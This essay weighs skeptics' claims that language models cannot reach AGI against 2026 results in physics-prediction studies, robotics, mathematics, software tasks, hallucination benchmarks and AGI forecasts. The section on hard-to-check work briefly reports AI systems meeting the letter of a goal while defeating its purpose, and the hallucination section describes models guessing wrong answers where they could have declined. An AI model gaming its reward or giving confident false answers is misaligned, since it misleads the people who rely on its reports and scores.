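Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted orbits in new solar systems almost perfectly. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, giving it some of the true values. If it had already learned something like Newton's law, it should have needed few of these values to predict the rest, but its predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas to fit data was run on the transformer's predicted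 forces for five samples of solar systems. It found a different formula for each sample, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When the same program used predictions from a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and speeds, it found Newton's law all five times.

In a smaller test, Vafa and colleagues gave three commercial models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, a planet's positions and ten values of the force on it, without saying that the values measured force. Most of the models' estimates of the remaining values were bad. All three could have recited Newton's law, so they apparently failed to identify it as the law that applied. The test covered only five solar systems.

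*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the main failure to how the experiment presented positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a separate token. At the start of training, the network represented neighbouring bins as no more related than two random words. It learned only roughly which bins were close together, and without accurate distances it could not compute a force that depends on distance.

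Liu and colleagues used the actual coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that the network learned to cope with its own small errors. It then learned the geometry of the ellipses very well, but the forces less well. To get the forces, they let it see only the last two positions. Over a short time step Δt, with a for the acceleration due to gravity, Newton's laws give approximately:

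next position = 2 × current position − previous position + a(Δt)²

Two positions and the force are therefore enough to find the next position. The table shows how accurately a simple formula could read each quantity from the network's internal activity, where 1 is perfect:

| Positions the network could see | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

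The network given 100 positions made better predictions, because fitting a curve to many points reduces the effect of noise. Its training did not favor Newton's method over Kepler's. So a transformer can represent Newtonian forces, but this one did so accurately only after people who knew the answer had restricted its input. Liu and colleagues also set an easier standard than Vafa and colleagues, because they looked for the force inside the network rather than requiring the network to use it in a new task.

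### Maps inside networks

Probing, which means reading a quantity from a network's internal activity, has produced the best evidence that sequence prediction can lead to a model of the world. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read from its activity which squares were black, white or empty. When they altered the activity to represent a different board, the network's suggested moves changed to fit, so the network was using its representation of the board. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that Llama 2 encodes the approximate latitude and longitude of places named in its input.

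Probing alone can mislead, since a probe may find information that the network never uses. Vafa and colleagues tested Othello networks by giving them new tasks. The networks almost always suggested legal moves, but when one had to reproduce the whole board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. It had learned as much of the board as its training required, which was still a good deal. After further training, a transformer already trained on Othello games identified which player had more pieces 95.6% of the time, against 75.4% for one without that earlier training.

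All these networks except Llama 2 and the three commercial models were trained on only one kind of sequence, and variety can change what a network learns. *What cognitive science can learn from AI* describes an experiment in which transformers trained on a few mathematical tasks behaved as if they had memorised them, while those trained on more than a certain number of tasks could also solve new ones. The orbit experiment is therefore strong evidence that accurate prediction does not guarantee understanding, but weak evidence about what a frontier LLM understands. By September 2026, ARC Prize was reporting that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules.

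### A language model in a robot's body

Games on a grid have exact rules, but LeCun's complaint is mainly about the physical world. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) put nine language models in control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model practised five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

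Astra succeeded in all 40 attempts at four tasks: playing the right melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor, and walking to its goal without moving any packages. All the other models also succeeded at the walking task every time. On the other six tasks, Astra succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts. All nine models together got five dishes into a dishwasher in 90 attempts, and no laundry into a washing machine.

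Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that the models also had help from a separate controller, which kept the robot balanced. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had pressed the box between its palms instead of gripping it with its fingers. Anthropic has likewise found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller trained for that robot. Astra briefly led another robotics benchmark, RoboDojo, ahead of specialised models. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* explains that Astra did so by excelling at tasks that need "book smarts", such as arranging digits to form the largest number, while struggling with precise movements.

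Some of the failures come from the connection between model and robot. Laurente-Ticong describes a test with real robot arms in which new control software, used with the same model, raised Astra's success at standing bottles upright from five attempts in ten to all ten and cut the median time from 16.6 minutes to 4. Astra is still slow because it has to pause for seconds before a movement, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*.

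Astra's successes are hard to reconcile with the claim that systems built on LLMs cannot predict the results of their actions. Its trouble with cloth, dishes and fingers fits the weaker claim that text and pictures teach a model little about touch and force, but poor hand control could also explain these failures.

### What the alternatives have demonstrated

None of the designs that skeptics propose yet handles nearly as wide a range of tasks as an LLM, but each has had some success on tasks where LLMs are weak or were until recently.

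LeCun's design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder E, turns a video frame x into a list of numbers E(x). Another network predicts E(y), the numbers for a later frame y, from E(x) and the action taken in between. Because the system doesn't have to predict every pixel, it can ignore details such as the movement of leaves. If the encoder gave every frame the same numbers, the predictions would be perfect but useless, so designers have to add safeguards against this. To act, the system predicts the results of many possible actions and chooses those that bring it closest to a picture of the goal.

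Meta trained V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, on more than a million hours of video and then on only 62 hours of robot recordings. The model picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in new surroundings in 65 to 80% of attempts. *Transformer* notes that such planning is still limited to fairly short, specific tasks. V-JEPA 2 is built from transformers, so its success supports learning from video but is little evidence against the transformer architecture.

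Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks imitating people is the wrong starting point. He wants agents to learn throughout their lives from the results of their actions. One of his contributions is temporal-difference learning, in which an agent corrects a prediction as soon as it has a better one. Suppose a program estimates its chance of winning a game at 50%, and one move later at 70%. With a learning rate of 0.1, it raises its estimate for the earlier position by a tenth of the difference, to 52%, without waiting for the game to end.

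In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and beat the best existing programs. In 2025 DeepMind's Dreamer, which combines reinforcement learning with a learned world model, found diamonds in the video game Minecraft without any human examples. Both systems had a clear goal and could practise in a simulation as often as they needed. Continual learning has proved harder. In 2024 Sutton and colleagues gave a standard network thousands of image-recognition tasks in sequence. Its accuracy on each new task fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th, because the network gradually lost its ability to learn. Continually resetting a few of its least useful units prevented this. Sutton's own approach also has to solve the problems of continual learning, so a change of architecture is not enough to escape them.

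Neurosymbolic systems have their clearest successes in mathematics. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, compared with ten for the best earlier program. A language model suggested new points and lines to draw, and a symbolic program deduced the consequences. In July 2025, however, general-purpose language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in ordinary language, without a symbolic engine. Symbolic tools remain valuable for checking long proofs and running exact calculations, and LLM agents now use them routinely. If using them makes an agent neurosymbolic, as Marcus says of Claude Code, then the systems he criticises already include the alternative he proposes.

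## What systems built on language models have achieved and where they fail

AlphaGeometry needed a symbolic engine to find its proofs. In autumn 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic proved theorems that specialists had been trying to prove for decades, and in the best-documented cases a symbolic program only checked the finished proof. These proofs contradicted several of the skeptics' predictions.

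### Three problems settled in autumn 2026

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all written by an unreleased model. One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A unique game consists of variables that can each take one of k values, and constraints on pairs of variables. In each constraint, choosing a value for one variable leaves exactly one permitted value for the other, as in "y is three hours later than x" on a clock face. If some assignment meets every constraint, it is easy to find one by trying each of the k values for a single variable and following the consequences. But the conjecture is that, for large enough k, it is NP-hard to tell games in which some assignment meets 99% of the constraints from games in which no assignment meets more than 1%.

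Theorists had already worked out what a proof of the conjecture would imply. For example, an algorithm from the 1990s splits any network into two groups so that the number of links between them is at least 87.8% of the maximum possible, and the proof implies that no fast algorithm can guarantee a noticeably better share unless P = NP. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. People supplied the problem and the prompt, and OpenAI published a version of the proof in Lean.

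On 18 October an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991. A wave can focus sharply for an instant, but the conjecture is that it cannot stay that sharp for long, so its average sharpness over a period is much lower than its peak. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (2026), the key to the proof is a new auxiliary differential equation. Human mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019.

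The theorem also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture is about thin tubes that point in all directions and overlap as much as possible. Quanta Magazine's *‘Once in a Century’ Proof Settles Math’s Kakeya Conjecture* (2025) explains that a number called the Minkowski dimension describes how fast their total volume shrinks as they get thinner. If this number could be 2.5 in three-dimensional space, tubes a hundred times thinner could take up a tenth of the volume. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved in 2025 that it must be 3, so the volume shrinks more slowly than any fixed power of the width. OpenAI had a Lean version of the general proof within a day and then asked outside experts how to publish it.

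Anthropic's result, posted on 2 December, concerns operators, which are rules that move every point of a space while respecting addition and scaling. A rotation of ordinary space, for example, maps the line along its axis into itself. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions (two or more), every operator maps some subspace into itself other than the zero point and the whole space. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space, which extends ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions, also has such a subspace that is closed, meaning that it contains all its limit points. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing a bounded operator that has none.

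The construction starts with operators on finite-dimensional spaces that send every vector to zero when applied enough times. It joins copies of these into ever larger systems through very small perturbations, and the limit of the sequence is the desired operator. Every finite stage has invariant subspaces, so the hard part is proving that none remains in the limit. CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026) traces the idea to an OpenAI manuscript of 27 September that solved a weaker problem. Claude read the manuscript on 5 November and had the proof by 14 November. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved its presentation.

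A proof checker can verify a proof, but a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) did this for Claude's proof. The auditors rebuilt the proof from the source files, ran three separate checkers, and confirmed that the statement is about Hilbert spaces rather than a broader class for which counterexamples already existed. They also deleted the word "closed" from the statement, and the check failed, as it should, because the theorem is false without that word. The finite linear combinations of a vector x and its images Tx, T²x and so on would then form an invariant subspace that is not the whole space.

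### How many attempts, and what kind of success

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a year was four. Frequent mention measures fame rather than difficulty, but it has the advantage that nobody chose the problems with AI in mind.

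OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to its model, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), and released results on 372 of them, or about 9%. By the company's account, 63% of the 372 are fully solved, about 6% of the total, and most of the others are solved in special cases. OpenAI has not published the list of failures, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), so nobody outside the company can study which kinds of problem were hardest for the model. A 6% success rate is still impressive, because the problems had defeated specialists and each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation.

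Only 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, are counterexamples, so the figures don't support discounting the results on the grounds that a machine can find counterexamples by patient search while general proofs need insight. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results but a quarter of human results over the previous decade. A counterexample can also take a good deal of insight, as Claude's operator did.

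### Whether the proofs only recombine what people wrote

Many of the new proofs use familiar techniques in unfamiliar places. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer writes that he found a favourite trick of his in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces a geometric shape with an object from the theory of dynamical systems, and he calls the solutions deeply creative. Henry Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* describes an AI proof about repeated quantum games that started where his own paper had stopped. It got past the obstacle with techniques that, he writes, specialists in other fields probably knew collectively.

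The best-documented example is an earlier result from 2026, on how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that a slightly skewed square grid was close to the best arrangement. An OpenAI model found arrangements with about 1% more pairs for each doubling of n, which compounds to about 22% more for a million points. According to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, the model used number systems from algebraic number theory, keeping the scale fixed and moving to a richer system at every step. The more natural approach, taking larger and larger pieces of a single system, only gives Erdős's bound again. Thomas Bloom, an expert on Erdős's problems, thinks people missed the model's approach because finding it required someone to work for a long time on the assumption that Erdős was wrong, and also to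 know a specialised part of number theory.

If "recombining" means using known tools in new ways, LLMs often recombine. So do mathematicians, who Sauer says have only a few tricks. Bitonti made the stronger claim that networks cannot discover anything beyond what people have already written. The proofs refute this, because no text contained the argument for the unit-distance result, or Claude's operator, before the models produced them.

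The models that produced these proofs were also trained with reinforcement learning, so the proofs don't refute a narrower claim about networks that have only learned to imitate text. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the people who built them, and argues that learning from rewards is what lets a system go beyond human knowledge. One example is the program AlphaGo, which in 2016 played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that broke a rule players learn as children. The move helped it win, and professionals now study such moves.

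Another complaint, fair in some cases, is that the machines find answers without explanations. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out as 17 million lines of Lean, and an attempt to turn it into ordinary mathematics had passed 250,000 pages, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Others soon shortened the code to 300,000 lines and even 76,000, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, but that is still far too long to read as an explanation. But Claude's paper on invariant subspaces is five pages long, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea quickly wrote a full walkthrough of it.

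### Crediting the model, the scaffold or the people

Marcus credits the success of Claude Code to hand-written rules around the model. For the same explanation to apply to OpenAI's proofs, they would have to depend on an elaborate scaffold, and most of the known facts suggest they did not. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper of 6 October came from a single prompt to a single agent. thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) adds that the prompt included an instruction to resolve the problem even if it was open. OpenAI wrote that the unit-distance proof came from a general-purpose model, without a scaffold for searching through proof strategies.

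For local smoothing, the proof in ordinary mathematical language existed a day before the Lean version, so Lean confirmed an argument that the model had already found. A proof checker may have supplied rewards during training, but that would make it part of how the model learned rather than a missing component that somebody had to add.

These are mostly the company's own statements. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, says people should treat claims about single prompts as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. Some outside evidence already exists. One user quoted by thezvi reports that agents running on publicly available models had solved some of the 372 problems before the release. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* describes how a mathematician got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the unit-distance result, and objects that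 OpenAI had run no controls to show that its newer model was smarter. This is a good objection to the claim of a sudden leap, although a model has much less to search when its user already knows that a conjecture is false. The reproduction doesn't support crediting the scaffold, since it was done with an ordinary product.

People contributed much more to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Steven Strogatz called Alpöge and Claude "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse." Nobody has published a comparison showing how far Claude would have got with a less skilled partner.

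### Software jobs that take people days

Mathematics is a narrow test of general intelligence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a measure that covers a wider range of work, mostly in software. Its staff pay skilled people to do a set of tasks, record how long they take, and then have AI agents attempt the same tasks. They fit a curve of roughly this form to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

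Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. With b at about 0.86, a model with a ten-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of ten-hour tasks and 20% of fifty-hour tasks. These lengths are human working times, and the model may finish much sooner.

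In March 2025 METR estimated the best model's horizon at just under an hour and found that this figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By February 2026 its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. The interval was so wide because few of METR's tasks were long enough to make such a capable model fail. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

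The restriction to "well-specified" tasks is important. METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and a program usually scores them. When METR looked at real open-source projects in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the tests in 38% of 18 cases, but all of it needed further work before the project could accept it. That model is long out of date, but the gap between passing tests and doing a job well is a reason not to assume that a model with a two-day horizon can replace an employee for two days.

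Language models have nonetheless completed some long jobs in real projects. Bun, which Anthropic owns, is a widely used program for running JavaScript. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), by Bun's creator Jarred Sumner, describes how Claude translated about 535,000 lines of its code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. If errors multiplied as LeCun argues, Claude should have failed after a tiny fraction of this work. But translation is an unusually favourable job. The model doesn't have to decide what the new program should do, because the old one defines it, and the old program's tests catch most mistakes.

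More output also doesn't guarantee proportionally more value. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that reported security flaws increased in 2026, but the more severe flaws increased less, and flaws that attackers exploited increased much less. In mathematics, METR thought acceleration was likely but hard to measure. The number of new papers had doubled in some areas in under a year, but that doesn't measure their quality.

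### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Hallucination is the weakness that skeptics mention most often, and it persists. Artificial Analysis tests models on factual questions and lets them decline to answer. What it calls the hallucination rate is the share of questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining:

| Model, autumn 2026 | Hallucination rate |
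|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The rate is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, not the share of all its answers that are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Of the remaining 400, a model with a rate of 59% would answer 236 wrongly and decline 164, while a model with a rate of 4% would answer 16 wrongly and decline 384. A model can also lower its rate by declining more often, even on questions it would have got right, so the rate is informative only together with accuracy.

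A 59% rate makes one of the strongest models available a risky source of facts, and it is a surprising weakness in a system that can prove hard theorems. But all four models are language models, so if guessing follows from predicting tokens, it is hard to explain why their rates range from 4% to 59%. Training and product decisions must account for much of the difference. The skeptics were right that larger and more capable models would not stop making things up by themselves, but they were wrong if they meant that no LLM could learn to say it doesn't know.

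### Work that is hard to check

The models succeed mostly where someone can recognise a right answer. The best evidence of how they perform elsewhere is Kirgis and colleagues' experiment in open-ended research, in which graders rejected both AI-written papers. R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program* lists the five failures Kirgis's team identified, including uncreative responses to flaws in a study's design and a gradual drift away from the instructions. During training, a program could not have scored any of these failures as easily as it can test code.

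The picture is similar in physics, where, according to Defector, an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens trying to get a realistic quantum theory of gravity and did not get one. The article argues that AI will master deductive fields before those that depend on experiments, because only experiments can decide between theories that are equally consistent. The need for experiments may limit how fast AI makes progress, but it is weaker evidence of a limit on AI's ability, because human physicists have to wait for the same experiments and have not found the theory either.

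Even in mathematics, models do worse at the part that Lean can't check. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the Lean code and the accompanying paper contain different arguments, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen believes the code solves the problem, so the fault was in the written explanation, which only a human reader can judge.

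LLMs also seem able to produce correct results that no machine has verified. Leech and colleagues count complete Lean certificates for 42% of the 372 problems, and the Hindustan Times counts only 127, or 34%, so most of the results rest on ordinary written argument. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, none of which had a Lean version, and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. More errors will probably turn up as people read the rest. But mathematicians were keen to find mistakes, and they should have found far more in the first week if the models could not judge an informal proof themselves.

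Success seems to depend on whether a task has a standard clear enough to train on. Training on an incomplete standard can make things worse. Dharna and colleagues give anecdotes about many systems that met the letter of a goal but defeated its purpose. The same search for reward can lead to a new proof or to a fault in the scoring. Much valuable work, such as managing people or choosing a research direction, has no score that would be safe to optimise. Nobody knows yet how far skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to such work.

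### How the skeptics' predictions have fared

The claim that these networks cannot produce new knowledge has proved false. The claim that small errors make very long outputs hopeless has also proved false, at least where a model can test or reread its own work. Landgrebe and Smith predicted that machines cannot cope with material absent from their training data, and every version of that prediction precise enough to test has failed.

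Marcus has a mixed record. R&D World credits him with predicting that GPT-5 would disappoint, as it did for many users on its release in 2025. He also argued that the benefits of scale had begun to fade. Later events fit that claim fairly well if he meant that larger pre-training runs alone would not be enough, since much of the progress has come from reinforcement learning and from more computation at the time of use. But he was wrong within a year if he meant that progress in LLMs would stall. His complaint that the models still do "stupid things all the time" is also still valid, and Brockman partly agrees, calling the technology "very jagged", superhuman at many tasks but unable to do some very basic ones.

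Many experts who were not skeptics also expected less. Before the summer of 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that a gold medal at the school olympiad was a good baseline for what the models could do. In October, OpenAI surprised theorists by disproving the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that every algorithm for SAT needs exponentially many steps in its hardest cases. Hundreds of papers had assumed it. The disproof does not affect the premise of the Ingenia theorem, because P may still differ from NP. An algorithm that takes about 2^√n steps, for example, would break the hypothesis without being polynomial. But the disproof shows that an argument from the hardness of a problem can fail even when nearly all experts believe the problem is that hard.

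LeCun's doubts about whether the models can deal with the physical world have held up better, since the models do poorly at chores such as dishes and laundry. So has the objection that deployed models do not keep learning as people do. Neither objection has much to do with mathematics, so the proofs are not evidence against either one.

Other predictions were too vague to be proved wrong. The claim that LLMs are "deeply flawed imitators", or do not really reason, is compatible with any result, because no one who makes it has named an achievement that would refute it. The claim that they fail outside their training data is also hard to test while companies keep that data secret, since a critic can always suppose that the data covered a successful answer. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains of skeptics who treat each feat as decisive until a machine achieves it. He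 writes that twenty years ago even his most skeptical colleagues would have accepted AI solutions to major mathematical problems as a sign to start worrying. His complaint applies to people who changed their test, but not to LeCun, who was asking about the physical world all along. Enthusiasts can be just as vague. Brockman's forecast of an AGI that is "still going to be jagged" would be hard to refute unless he says which failures an AGI could still have.

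## Surveys, forecasts and what the arguments do to a timeline

Whether LLMs are enough for AGI is a separate question from when AGI will arrive. Both skeptics and enthusiasts often quote a survey about the first question to answer the second.

### The 76% who doubted current approaches

The skeptics' favourite survey appears in *Future of AI Research* (AAAI, 2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a large society of AI researchers. The report presents the views of a panel of 24 researchers and the answers of 475 people to a questionnaire. Asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

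That wording covers more than language models, although The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, mentions only those. It is also ambiguous, because reasoning models were only a few months old at the time, and one respondent may have counted reinforcement learning on checkable tasks as a current approach while another counted it as new. The question also gave no date, so someone who expected a new architecture to produce AGI in 2029 would have answered "unlikely", as would someone who thought AGI impossible.

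Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. They chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% answered the questions about reasoning, but only 31% answered those about AI with a physical body. If only 31% answered the AGI questions too, the 76% would be about 112 people out of 147. The sampling error would still be only about 7 percentage points, so a bigger concern is whether the people who chose to answer were typical.

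The figure also does not mean that AI researchers give current approaches a 24% chance, because one respondent who put the chance at 1% and another who put it at 40% could both have ticked "unlikely".

In the same survey, 61.8% of those who answered the reasoning questions thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. A few months later, language models reached the gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad without a symbolic engine, which counts against that view. According to The Decoder, the panel's list of weaknesses included long-term planning, continual learning, memory for particular events and contact with the physical world. Planning has since improved a great deal, but continual learning and physical work are still weak points.

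### Surveys that ask for a date

Since 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts have asked people who have published at leading AI conferences when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the October 2023 survey, in which the combined answers of 2,778 researchers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) covers the next survey, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 but did not publish until September 2026. Its 50% date was 2042, compared with 2061 in the first survey.

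Only about 10% of the researchers invited in 2024 replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 answers. It thinks people at the leading AI companies are underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the conferences it draws on. The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. The 50% date for machines being able to take over every occupation was 2098, which is 56 years later than the date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close together. AI Impacts can't fully explain the gap, which is much larger than the five-year change between surveys.

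Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median respondent to the 2024 survey expected AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class in about 2054. But OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. When former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted something similar in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

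The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the spring 2026 round. For the panel, AGI means a system that beats experts in the top tenth at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the panel's median date was 2050.

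One way to judge how much weight that date deserves is to check the panel's earlier forecasts, as Todd, who sits on the panel, has done. He had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was more than most panellists expected. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The superforecasters did worst, the AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress, and only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. Todd had argued in 2025 for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he has a stake in this, but the figures are easy to check.

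The misses are a good reason to make the panel's date earlier, though perhaps not by much. They concern benchmarks and company revenue. The forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment, and a definition that includes 90% of non-physical work at a limited cost is closer to those forecasts than to a mathematics test.

Other forecasts are much earlier. The main question about general AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, requires a single system that can, among other things, pass a long Turing test and assemble a model car. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) gives the site's early 2026 forecast as a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. The article misstates the result of the 2023 AI Impacts survey, so its figures need some caution. It also reports that Elon Musk predicted AGI for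 2025 and then for 2026. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, published in October 2026, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". As Lee points out, it gives no definition of AGI, so nobody will be able to judge whether the prediction was right.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 |
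| The same survey | Machines can take over every occupation | 50% by 2098 |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | One system passes a set of tests, including a physical one | 50% by 2033 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AI beats top experts at 90% of non-physical work | Median 2050 |
| *AI 2027* team, November 2026 | AI does all the work of AI research better than people | Probably 2027 |

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters. It found that all had shortened their estimates in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable, and both findings still hold.

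### How one team kept changing its mind

The AI Futures Project, the small organisation behind *AI 2027*, publishes its reasoning in unusual detail. Its first scenario, in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research in 2027. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, considered 2027 only the most likely single year. His median was already 2028, and other members' medians were later. The most likely year comes before the median when a forecast has a long tail of possible delays.

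In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model had. Some newspapers reported this as a retreat, but AI Futures Project says in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that those reports contained substantial errors. By April 2026 the forecasts were moving earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

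The team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) contains a calculation simple enough to repeat. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up programmers today, U the factor that corresponds to an automated coder, and d the number of months in which u − 1 doubles. The wait in months is then:

d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

In August, Kokotajlo estimated u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5, which gives a wait of 21 months, until spring 2028. This date depends heavily on inputs that nobody has measured well. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 4 in April, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considers too low. The wait becomes 33 months with u = 1.2, or 42 months with u = 2 and a doubling time of ten months. Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that three methods gave him nearly the same date, but he had chosen the inputs to all three by judgement.

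In November the team revised its forecast again. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi quotes the team's new view that an AI able to take over AI research will probably arrive in 2027, and that there is a 35 to 65% chance of an AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. Eli Lifland, another member, had put his median for the first milestone at about 2030. The main reason for the change was METR's finding about research at Anthropic. thezvi also expects rapid progress, but gives the first milestone a somewhat less than 50% chance of arriving in 2027 and thinks some people are overreacting.

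These forecasts assume that AI will advance as fast as the technology allows, which may not happen. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A forecast that allowed for a slowdown would give later dates.

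### What a good argument against LLMs does to the date

Suppose someone is now persuaded that LLMs will never be enough. How much later should they expect AGI? Let p be the probability that LLMs are enough. Let F₁(T) be the probability of AGI by date T if they are, and F₂(T) the probability if they are not. Then:

P(AGI by T) = p F₁(T) + (1 − p) F₂(T)

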